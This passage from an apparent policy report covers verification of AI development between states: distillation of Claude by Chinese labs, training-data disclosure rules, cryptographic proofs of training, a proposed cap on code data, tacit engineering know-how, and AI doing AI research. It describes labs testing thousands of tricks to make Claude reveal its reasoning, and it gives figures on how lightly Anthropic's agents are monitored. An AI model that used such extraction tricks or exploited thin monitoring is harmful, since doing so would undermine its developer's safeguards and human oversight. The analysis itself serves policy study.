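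| Moonshot | About 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 3.4 million | Not stated |
| Xiaomi | Just over 400,000 | Not stated |

According to Anthropic, the laboratories mostly used proxy services that opened accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. Some bought transcripts from resellers, and others passed their own customers' requests to Claude without the customers' knowledge. One laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning, and used the successful tricks in a larger campaign.

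China rejects the accusations. In July, after American officials threatened sanctions, the commerce ministry said the accusations had no factual basis and pointed out that Chinese and American models were being released close together, according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). In September, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms.

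Both sides' cases have gaps. The exchange counts are Anthropic's own, and they don't show how many of the answers went into training or how much those answers helped. The agencies' advisory states that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. On the Chinese side, close release dates prove little, since a developer can gather 12 million exchanges in two weeks. The complaint about double standards is partly fair as it applies to the technique. But Chinese developers publish the models in question for anyone to use, whereas the American complaint is about fake accounts and stolen cards.

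The distillation campaigns collected enough exchanges to matter. ARI estimated that fine-tuning takes millions of curated examples, and Anthropic found in its own research that distillation significantly improves coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the public, but keeping a model private means giving up revenue.

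The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported in September that China's internet regulator was investigating data going the other way, specifically whether the two companies had sent sensitive user data to Claude. Stan adds that officials had summoned all seven laboratories and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot, but had not decided on any penalty. Neither company has commented, and the account rests on a single outlet's sources. If it is right, each exchange may have given China a training example and an American company a Chinese user's question, so neither government could measure the flow from its own losses alone.

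By mid-October the United States had not put any of the companies on its export blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). Anthropic had meanwhile stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which had been one way to extract reasoning. The agencies recommended that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. That would make the data less valuable but would also hurt customers wrongly suspected of distillation.

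### What developers already have to declare

The European Union and California both require developers to publish information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires anyone offering a general-purpose model there to fill in a summary template that the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers of new models have had to comply since August 2025, while those with older models have until August 2027. California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems that the public in California can use.

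| | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three ranges for each type of content | Number of data points, in general ranges |
| Web data | Names of the top 10% of domains by amount collected | Sources or owners, in a high-level summary |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer has licences | Whether the developer bought or licensed data |
| User data | Whether the developer used it, and from which services | Whether the data include personal information |
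| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it, and which models on the market wrote it | Whether the developer used it |

The EU's ranges for text are below 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, and most frontier models probably fall into the top one. The EU's question about synthetic data is more useful for measuring parity. A developer that distilled Claude would have to name it, and a false answer would break European law. California's law has no equivalent question.

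Neither law has a category for reinforcement learning environments, and neither requires developers to show how much each source contributed to a model's abilities. Both also leave out the models a rival would most want to know about. The EU law excludes systems built exclusively for defence or national security, and it generally does not require a summary for a model that its developer uses only internally. California's law exempts national-security systems that only federal bodies can use.

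These gaps make sense given the legislators' aims. The European template is meant to help copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work, and California's law to inform consumers. Both leave room for trade secrets, but Elon Musk's company xAI still sued California at the end of 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal some. A company that objects to telling the public what kinds of data it uses would be much less willing to tell a rival state.

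Neither system routinely checks the data itself. The EU's AI Office can request information and fine developers, but it doesn't compare summaries with training files. AB 2013 has no audits or penalties of its own. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes one improvement, in which a developer signs a statement of its data sources, code and settings, and ties it to a digital fingerprint of the finished model so that nobody can move the statement to a different model. But the signature only proves who made the statement, not that it is true.

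### How proof of training data works

To check a declaration, a verifier needs evidence that the declared data produced the model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to get it in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer hands over the training data in order, the training code, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. The verifier then uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. For each document, the verifier works out

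gain = loss at the checkpoint before − loss at the checkpoint after

The gain should be unusually large for documents the developer declares it used between those two checkpoints. If it is no larger than for similar documents from elsewhere in the dataset, the developer probably used other documents. The verifier can also rerun suspicious stretches of training.

The method requires few resources, but it is better at catching developers who claim data they didn't use than those who hide data they did. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) points out that a model can show every expected sign of training on the declared data and still have learned from other data. Under a treaty, such undeclared data would be the main worry.

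Liu and Sharma's own system records every training step as it happens. The software takes short digital fingerprints of the model's parameters, the optimiser (the part of the training program that adjusts them) and the batch of data. It signs each record and links it to the one before, so changing any record later breaks the chain. It also replays a random sample of steps to check that the declared data and code give the recorded result. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the system made training at most 1.19 times slower and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

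How well random replay works depends on how much a developer hides. Suppose the system replays each step with probability p and a developer cheats on k steps. Leaving aside the system's other checks, the chance of escaping is

(1 − p)^k

With p = 0.5%, a developer who cheats on 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run has a 0.7% chance of escaping detection, while one who cheats on 50 steps has a 78% chance. Replay therefore catches large violations reliably but would probably miss a small, valuable dataset like LIMO's.

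Liu and Sharma's method has two conditions that would worry a rival state. To detect both hidden data and false claims to have left data out, a verifier needs access to the training data as well as the model. With the model alone, the method protects only against hidden data. The fast version also relies on a scrambled program running on the developer's machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or modify it. That assumption may be reasonable for a university laboratory competing on a leaderboard, but an intelligence service would have the skill and the motive to try to tamper with the program.

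Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for that trust. They prove mathematically that a statement is true and reveal nothing else, so a developer could prove facts about its data without showing it. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses them to show that a developer trained a model on a particular approved dataset. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first locks in its dataset and model with a cryptographic commitment and proves that one produced the other. Auditors can then ask for the result of any calculation on the data, such as the share of tokens that are code. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) discusses related work on certifying statistics of a dataset without revealing any examples.

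*OVIG* (2026) judges current proof systems too expensive and difficult for routine use in training large models. According to Liu and Sharma, one of the faster systems needs just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a model with a trillion parameters would need about a day per step, and a frontier training run has many thousands of steps.

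All of these methods apply to a training run that the developer has declared. They can't reveal a second run in a data centre that nobody has found. A developer could also carry on training after the certified run, so inspectors would have to compare the certified model with the one in use.

### A 5% cap on code

The most specific proposal for limiting the content of training data comes from Scher, who suggests that a treaty might cap coding tokens at 5% of a model's training data. The cap is meant to prevent AI systems that could do AI research themselves. He offers it as an example, alongside a maximum score on tests of AI research skill.

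Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, of which 17%, or about 2.7 trillion, were code. A 5% cap on code would have allowed 780 billion. That is still more than the 500 billion tokens, mostly code, that Meta used in 2023 to turn its general model Llama 2 into Code Llama, a specialised programming model.

The drafters would have to define code. Python files clearly count, but web-page markup, spreadsheet formulas, mathematical typesetting, and a forum post that explains an algorithm in English are less clear. The drafters would also have to choose between counting unique tokens and counting every token the model processes. If the cap applied to unique tokens, Meta could have trained on its 780 billion four times. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, that is equivalent to about 2.9 trillion fresh tokens, more than Llama 3 had without a cap.

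Counting every processed token closes that loophole but leaves another. A developer could keep all 2.7 trillion tokens of code and add other text until the total reached about 53 trillion. For a model of the same size, this would take 3.4 times as much compute, a real burden for a state with a ceiling on chips but a smaller one for a state without. A cap on the number of coding tokens, rather than their share, would prevent this.

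Reinforcement learning raises a further problem, because a model learning to program writes a great deal of code during training. Counting that code toward the cap could rule out most training on programming tasks, but exempting it would let a developer move training on code from pretraining to reinforcement learning, where it may be more effective anyway.

Inspectors who had the complete dataset could easily measure the share of code in it. By sorting 10,000 randomly chosen passages, they could estimate a share of 5% to within about 0.4 percentage points. Proving that the dataset is complete is harder. Scher writes that methods like Choi and colleagues' need more research before anyone could use them for this. He also notes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, which makes the test scores less reliable as a second check.

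Scher also suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated data and which models may generate it. Inspectors would have to recognise AI-written text, which detection software often fails to do once someone has paraphrased it. Rules about which models may generate data are easier to define, but inspectors would need records from whoever ran those models.

### Limits on data transfers

The United States already restricts some transfers of data to its rivals. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 covers bulk sales and other deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to Americans' sensitive personal data. The thresholds apply to a 12-month period and count people or devices:

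| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Fingerprints, face scans and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Names linked to other personal identifiers | 100,000 people |

The rule bans sales by data brokers outright and allows some employment, investment and supplier contracts if the company meets security requirements. It applies even to anonymised or encrypted data.

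As a definition, this works much better than a cap on code, because a person is a clear unit and a company can usually tell how many people are in its files. But the US government enforces the rule through American companies' own records and audits, which a treaty partner would not see. China has its own controls. ARI reports that Chinese companies need government approval before exporting data that affect national security, the economy, social stability or public health. Neither state can check how the other applies its published rules.

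The American rule also doesn't cover most of what matters for frontier models, including public text, mathematics problems and practice environments. Most of the 190 million exchanges with Claude would fall outside it too, because explanations of how to fix a program aren't personal information about Americans, such as medical records. The rule is better suited to its purpose of protecting people from surveillance and blackmail.

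Two states that wanted to limit distillation would need a different check. The company that runs the stronger model has records of the model's output, and the company accused of copying has its own training data. A neutral inspector, or software that both sides trusted, could compare the two and report only how much text they shared. This would catch transcripts bought from resellers as well as those collected directly, since the words would be the same. It would miss translated or rewritten text, and it couldn't cover customers whose conversations the provider had agreed not to keep.

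## Engineering know-how that is not written down

Some of a developer's ability to train models exists only as skill in its engineers, so a rival that stole every file would still lack it. Chinese developers have usually followed the frontier within months, which suggests that AI know-how spreads faster than the skills behind nuclear bombs or jet engines. Nobody can measure this know-how directly. Outsiders can at best estimate how much more compute one developer needs than another for the same result, and that figure also reflects differences in methods and data.

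### Tacit know-how and algorithmic secrets

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist working in mid-twentieth-century Britain. Dennis quotes Polanyi's summary in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*: "we can know more than we can tell." Polanyi had a political motive. He opposed state planning of science, and governments could not manage research if only working researchers understood how it was done.

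In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) defines explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store and copy. Tacit knowledge is the rest, and some of it may be impossible to write down. The usual example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but almost nobody can explain.

Algorithmic secrets are explicit knowledge. Suppose a developer has found a better schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model's parameters. A departing engineer could write the schedule on a card, and a rival could use it the same day. The ability to recognise from a slightly odd loss curve that a training run will fail next week is closer to tacit know-how, because the engineer may be right without being able to explain how they knew.

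Skills can also move from one category to the other. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Later, manufacturers built the skill into machines that any laboratory could buy.

### Laboratories that copied a laser

The classic study of tacit knowledge is about the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. It worked at much higher gas pressure than earlier designs. It was small and cheap, with parts costing between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version could make another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and at five in North America that had passed on the technique.

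The British laboratories had journal articles, preprints and internal reports to work from. Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had built a working laser itself. Of the 12 transfers of knowledge he traced, four involved someone moving for a long period. Two attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built a working laser failed.

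Contact helped because the experts did not know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a heavy capacitor that had to sit close to the top electrode. Anyone who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold it there. Someone with only the circuit diagram, which was correct but didn't show the length of the wire, would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and the longer wire stopped the laser from working.

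The experts could also mislead people by accident. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British group found this impossible. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Some of the difficulty came from secrecy. Scientists told Collins that they answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. His study therefore can't separate the delay caused by tacit knowledge from the delay caused by concealment, and he concedes that a laboratory could have reinvented the laser without help. Collins (2001) reports a more extreme case in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*. Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in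 sapphire, and he attributes at least part of that delay to missing tacit knowledge.

### Whether bomb-making skill can disappear

Skills that exist only in people can be lost when those people die. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the skill of making nuclear weapons could be lost this way. The physics would survive in textbooks, but if nobody designed or built a bomb for about two generations, a state that wanted one would have to reinvent much of the craft.

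In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing an atomic bomb. Less than three years later, his laboratory at Los Alamos, part of the American wartime Manhattan Project, had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of their work was practical, such as casting high explosive without cracks or bubbles.

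MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the weapons laboratories. Designers said even programs with up to a million lines of code only approximated an explosion, and they considered a prediction good if it came within 25% of the measured yield. New designers took at least five years to become useful. One designer tried to write down everything he knew in a secret textbook but gave up.

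The third kind of evidence comes from other countries' bomb programmes:

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years | Tried to copy an earlier bomb? | Had staff from an earlier programme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
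| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but took longer to build it than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain had several veterans of Los Alamos, including Fuchs himself until his arrest in 1950. Its engineers still couldn't stop the explosive blocks from shrinking unevenly in their moulds, and filled the gaps with adhesive tape. According to American officials, China later gave Pakistan a proven design, but the Pakistanis needed several more years to make it work.

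These dates are weaker evidence than they look. Every country in the table also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which could account for much of the time. Britain took longer than the Soviet Union despite having people who had done the work before, probably because Stalin gave his programme far more resources. The first tests of the later programmes all seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if the craft is hard to learn from a distance. Three of the four countries that built hydrogen bombs after the United States also moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs faster than it had. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge most of these problems and conclude only that a lack of skill slows a programme.

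A pause in practice has caused problems at least once. The United States stopped nuclear testing for three years from 1958, and interviewees recalled that colleagues came to trust their computer models too much during the pause. When testing resumed, one experiment showed that the models had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on certain weapons.

Around 2000, the United States needed to make more Fogbank, a secret warhead material it had last produced in the 1980s. It had kept few records, and most of the experts had left. Engineers rebuilt the process from the records, but the product was faulty. They eventually found that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential, though the original workers hadn't known it mattered. Recovering the lost skill took years rather than generations.

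In 2012 Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke described how the American nuclear weapons laboratories had restored confidence in their expertise after the last American nuclear test in 1992. The laboratories relied more on simulation and on experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. On this account, an institution can replace a lost skill with a different one. But the laboratories had not run a full nuclear test to check whether the new skill was as good as the old one.

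A long ban on very large AI training runs might gradually erode the skill of carrying them out. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats this kind of erosion as one of the things that make disarmament hard to reverse. Bomb designers could not practise on a smaller scale, but AI engineers would keep practising on smaller training runs, so they would probably lose the skill more slowly and less completely.

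### What engineers learn from training large models

Developers' published accounts of their training runs show that much of this know-how is about keeping a run stable. In 2022 Meta released the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model it had trained on 992 chips over about two months. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. Several times the loss shot up instead of falling, and the engineers restarted from an earlier saved copy of the model with a lower learning rate.

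Google's engineers saw about 20 such spikes while training their PaLM model the same year. They fixed them by going back about 100 steps and skipping the next few hundred batches of data. They suspected the data at first, but the same batches caused no trouble at a different point in training. Google published the fix, so anyone can use it, although nobody could fully explain why it worked. The laser builders were in a similar position, and one told Collins he had four theories of his device that contradicted each other.

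Developers also have to judge which results from small experiments will hold up in a large run. Suppose design X reaches a loss of 3.00 in a small test and design Y reaches 3.05. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts X's loss by 4% and Y's by 5%, Y overtakes X before the run is 100 times larger. At 100,000 times the compute, Y's loss is 2.36 and X's is 2.45, so a team that chose X from the small test would have the worse design. Tests at intermediate sizes would reveal the difference in slope, but they use more chips, and experienced researchers can get by with fewer of them. Yi Tay, who left Google to co-found the start-up Reka, wrote in 2024 that his team couldn't afford systematic tests at every size and relied heavily on instincts they had formed at Google.

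Choosing the mixture of training data is a similar problem. For Llama 3, Meta trained small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict how a large model would perform. It settled on roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. Any rival can copy these percentages, but they are much less useful to one whose "general knowledge" collection contains different text.

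Training runs on large clusters are often interrupted. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or nearly eight a day. The cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because Meta's software restarted the run automatically in almost every case. Skill that engineers once exercised by hand is now built into that software, much as a PCR machine automates lab work that was once manual.

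This kind of progress can be quick. In a discussion that OpenAI published in April 2025, Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, estimated that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4, which had taken hundreds two years earlier. But those people would have OpenAI's internal software and years of experience, so a new team elsewhere would need more people. Training GPT-4.5, the frontier model, was still hard. The engineers described chasing what looked like several separate bugs, most of which came from a single, rare error in a standard function for adding numbers. Most of the team had thought that explanation the least likely.

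### What thieves can take in files

Trade-secret cases show how much of a developer's know-how is already in writing. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023 he had copied more than 1,000 files about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one machine. He pasted the contents into a notes application, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He was setting up his own AI company in China at the time. The company told prospective investors in one document that it had experience with Google's computing platform and only needed to replicate and upgrade it.

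The trial did not test that promise, so the case shows what someone can carry out of a building but not whether the files would have been enough. They were probably more useful than a journal article about a laser, because software contains exact instructions, including many details that its authors would never think to mention. But Google wrote its cluster software for its own chips and buildings, so someone would have had to adapt it.

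A South Korean case suggests, if the allegations are true, that written instructions are most useful alongside people who know how to apply them. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten people over the transfer of Samsung's memory-chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT. They allege that one former Samsung employee copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand, and that CXMT hired other Samsung engineers, who adapted the process to its equipment.

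A developer's most valuable file is the finished model. Someone who stole its parameters could run the model immediately without any of the skill that went into making it, but the theft would help much less with training the next model, which requires know-how.

### Why AI is easier to imitate than a fighter jet

Some scholars think that advanced technology has become harder to copy. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) compares China with an earlier rising power, Germany before the First World War. Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought fairly quickly, but China has spent far longer trying to match American fighter jets, despite access to global markets and cyber-espionage. Gilli and Gilli argue that this is because weapons have become so much more complex that an imitator must solve most of the problems again.

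Complex systems fail in many small ways. In War on the Rocks, the same scholars cite a rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of software. At that rate, a jet with ten million lines of code would have 59,000 defects to find. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), they argue that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. If AI depended on unwritten know-how in the same way, the lag should be years. Reasoning models are a good test, because OpenAI kept its method secret. It released a preview of o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, and reported roughly the same score as the full version of o1 on a difficult mathematics contest. DeepSeek also published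 its method and the model itself, which made reasoning models even easier for others to imitate.

Language models differ from jets in ways that help imitators. Engine failure on one flight in a thousand would be disastrous, but a model with the same error rate on questions would be excellent. Engineers can test a change to a training recipe on a small model in days, without risking a pilot. Imitators can also distill the leader's model and use open software and research papers.

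Just knowing that something works is also a large advantage. MacKenzie makes this point about the atomic bomb. Before 1945 most governments doubted that anyone could build one, and afterwards the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into a national priority. Daniel Selsam, another of the GPT-4.5 researchers, said something similar about AI in the OpenAI discussion.

Tacit know-how may still matter even though the lag is only seven months. Chinese developers may have followed so closely partly through distillation, which copies a model's abilities without requiring all the skill behind them. China's exit controls also suggest that Beijing regards its engineers as hard to replace. The gap has narrowed and widened since 2023 without closing for good, but Chinese developers have had fewer advanced chips throughout, so the lag could come from missing skill, missing chips or both. Even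 so, Gilli and Gilli's argument fits jet engines better than language models.

### Measuring skill by what is left over

Since nobody can observe know-how directly, researchers infer it from results. They compare how much compute two developers need to reach the same score and attribute the difference, which economists call a residual, to everything other than compute.

Suppose developer A reaches a given score with 10^25 operations and developer B needs 4 × 10^25. The residual is 4, and it combines at least three things:

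4 = methods × data × skill

If secret methods account for the whole factor of 4, one stolen document could close the gap. If skill does, B may have to hire A's engineers or spend years training its own. Methods, skill and data could also each contribute a factor of about 1.6, since 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 is roughly 4. An outsider sees only the total. A could separate the parts by training models with its own methods on B's data and with B's methods on its own data, but the rivals would have to share what they want to protect.

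Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, carried out the largest study of this kind, on 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, its release period and its developer:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

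Here y is the score as a fraction, adjusted for guessing. The developer term shows how much better a company's models do than those of small developers with the same compute. Dividing it by 0.789 and raising 10 to that power converts it into a multiple of compute. Microsoft's term is 1.407, so its models do as well as if they had had

10^(1.407 / 0.789) ≈ 61 times as much compute

For DeepSeek the factor is only 2.3. A negotiator might conclude that Microsoft was about 27 times as efficient as DeepSeek, but the result depends heavily on which models the comparison includes. Mertens and colleagues also ran the analysis on just the 61 larger models from major developers. Their coefficients imply these ratios:

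| Developer | Efficiency relative to DeepSeek, all 809 models | Efficiency relative to DeepSeek, 61 larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Google | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Meta | 2.1 | 0.1 |

Among larger models, Microsoft's lead almost vanishes, and Meta goes from twice as efficient as DeepSeek to about a seventh as efficient. OpenAI's figure looks steady, but in the full sample it could be anywhere from a fifth as efficient as small developers to more than 500 times as efficient. Outsiders also had to guess how much compute several of the leading private models used. If a guess is three times too high, the developer looks a third as efficient as it really is.

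Some of the apparent efficiency comes from other models. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on textbook-style material that OpenAI's models had written. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, one of the study's most efficient models, by cutting down a larger model and training the smaller version to imitate the original. Minitron's total doesn't include the compute for the larger model. Mertens and colleagues list such teacher models among the possible ingredients of a company's "secret sauce", along with data, fine-tuning and engineering.

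Even a perfect estimate for a company would not describe all its models. After adjusting for compute and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as models from the same developer at the 10th. A state with several developers would have a wider spread, and a treaty would have to specify which model represents the state.

Mertens and colleagues also found that compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Estimated training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models at the two ends of their data, and a change that large outweighs almost anything else. Two rivals with equal chips would differ far less in compute, so know-how would account for more of any performance gap between them. The study also leaves out reasoning models, where Kaplan's figures for GPT-4o and o3 show large gains at nearly equal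 pretraining loss.

### Other signs of skill

Replication time, the delay before a second developer matches a result, is easy to observe when both models are public. But like the dates of the first bomb tests, it depends on resources and motivation as well as skill. The four months DeepSeek took with R1 might reflect skilled engineers, a team that had already been working on the problem, or help from another company's model. A state could also make itself look slow by holding its models back.

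Hardware utilisation, the fraction of chips' peak speed that engineers achieve, is a more precise measure. Google calculated 21% for GPT-3 and 46% for PaLM, and Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3. But engineers can raise the figure by choosing a network design that keeps chips busy, even if the network learns less from each operation.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how easily utilisation can mislead as a measure of engineering skill. Its published figures imply about 3.3 × 10^24 operations in 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining, or about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second on each chip. That is 35% of the chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which most developers used at the time. DeepSeek did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, and its utilisation was only about 17% when measured against the 8-bit peak. The lower figure makes the company look half as skilled, even though getting 8-bit training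 to work at this size was an engineering achievement.

Utilisation also cannot exceed 100%, so a developer at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5 by using its chips better, whereas the savings from better methods have no such limit. States could reasonably declare utilisation as a correction to a chip count, but it covers only one part of know-how.

Pay gives a rough idea of how much companies value the skill. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed his description of the offers. A company could pay that much for a person's judgement, the secrets they remember or the colleagues who might follow them, without having to disclose which.

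Two states could in principle test skill directly by giving a team from each state the same chips, data and time, then comparing the resulting models. This would remove differences in chips and data from the residual, leaving methods and skill. But each side would have a reason to send a weaker team or hold back its best methods, since a poor result might lead to a higher limit on its chips. A small test would also miss the skills that matter only in very large runs, while a large test would require training a frontier model in front of a rival.

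## When AI systems do the research

AI systems now do much of the coding and experimental work at frontier developers. A developer's research capacity therefore depends less on how many people it employs, and more on how good its models are and how many chips it can spare to run them. Some research labour is now easier to count, because it runs on chips. But a chip count doesn't measure how much research a model does on each chip, and a state could suddenly increase its capacity by stealing a model.

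### How a model adds to research labour

To add a hundred human researchers, a developer has to find them, hire them and wait while they learn its systems. To add a hundred AI agents, it starts more copies of a model it already has. The main limit is chips:

AI research labour = chips running research agents × hours × useful work per chip-hour

An inspector might be able to measure the first two terms. The third rises whenever the developer trains a better model. In the production formula for research, some of the labour L now runs on the same hardware as the experiments K.

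### Which tasks have moved, and which still need people

The most detailed evidence comes from one company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

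Claude is good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

In a more open-ended project, Anthropic asked whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that it closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while a team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

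*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) uses eight AI research tasks to test how well a model designs experiments. The model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent does the programming, so that coding skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt stops after 40 hours of H100 chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. The study compared 20 models with 24 human experts, using the best human attempt on each task. The experts needed 2.3 times as much experimental compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score. With only eight tasks, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The model's runs cost about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run.

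People are still better than AI models at choosing what to study. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had mostly agreed. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that in political economy the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

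People also check the results. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If AI does 90% of a project ten times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole project goes only about five times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could make it only ten times faster.

### Anthropic's three measures

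In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI development. Days later the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic produced the first measure. Staff sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated that contribution on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading roughly means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction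 while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The sharp rise is probably real, but the exact percentage depends on how the company divides work into tasks and on how accurately Claude estimates its own contribution. A rival state could not check either without reading the company's internal messages.

By the second measure, people watch little of this work directly. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people read around 50 of them.

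For the third measure, Anthropic recorded how it divided its compute between AI development and safety research during one week in July. It cautioned that safety research often needs less compute, so the split doesn't show how much effort goes into safety. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". The compute split is the only one of the three measures that corresponds to something physical.

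### METR's estimate of the speedup

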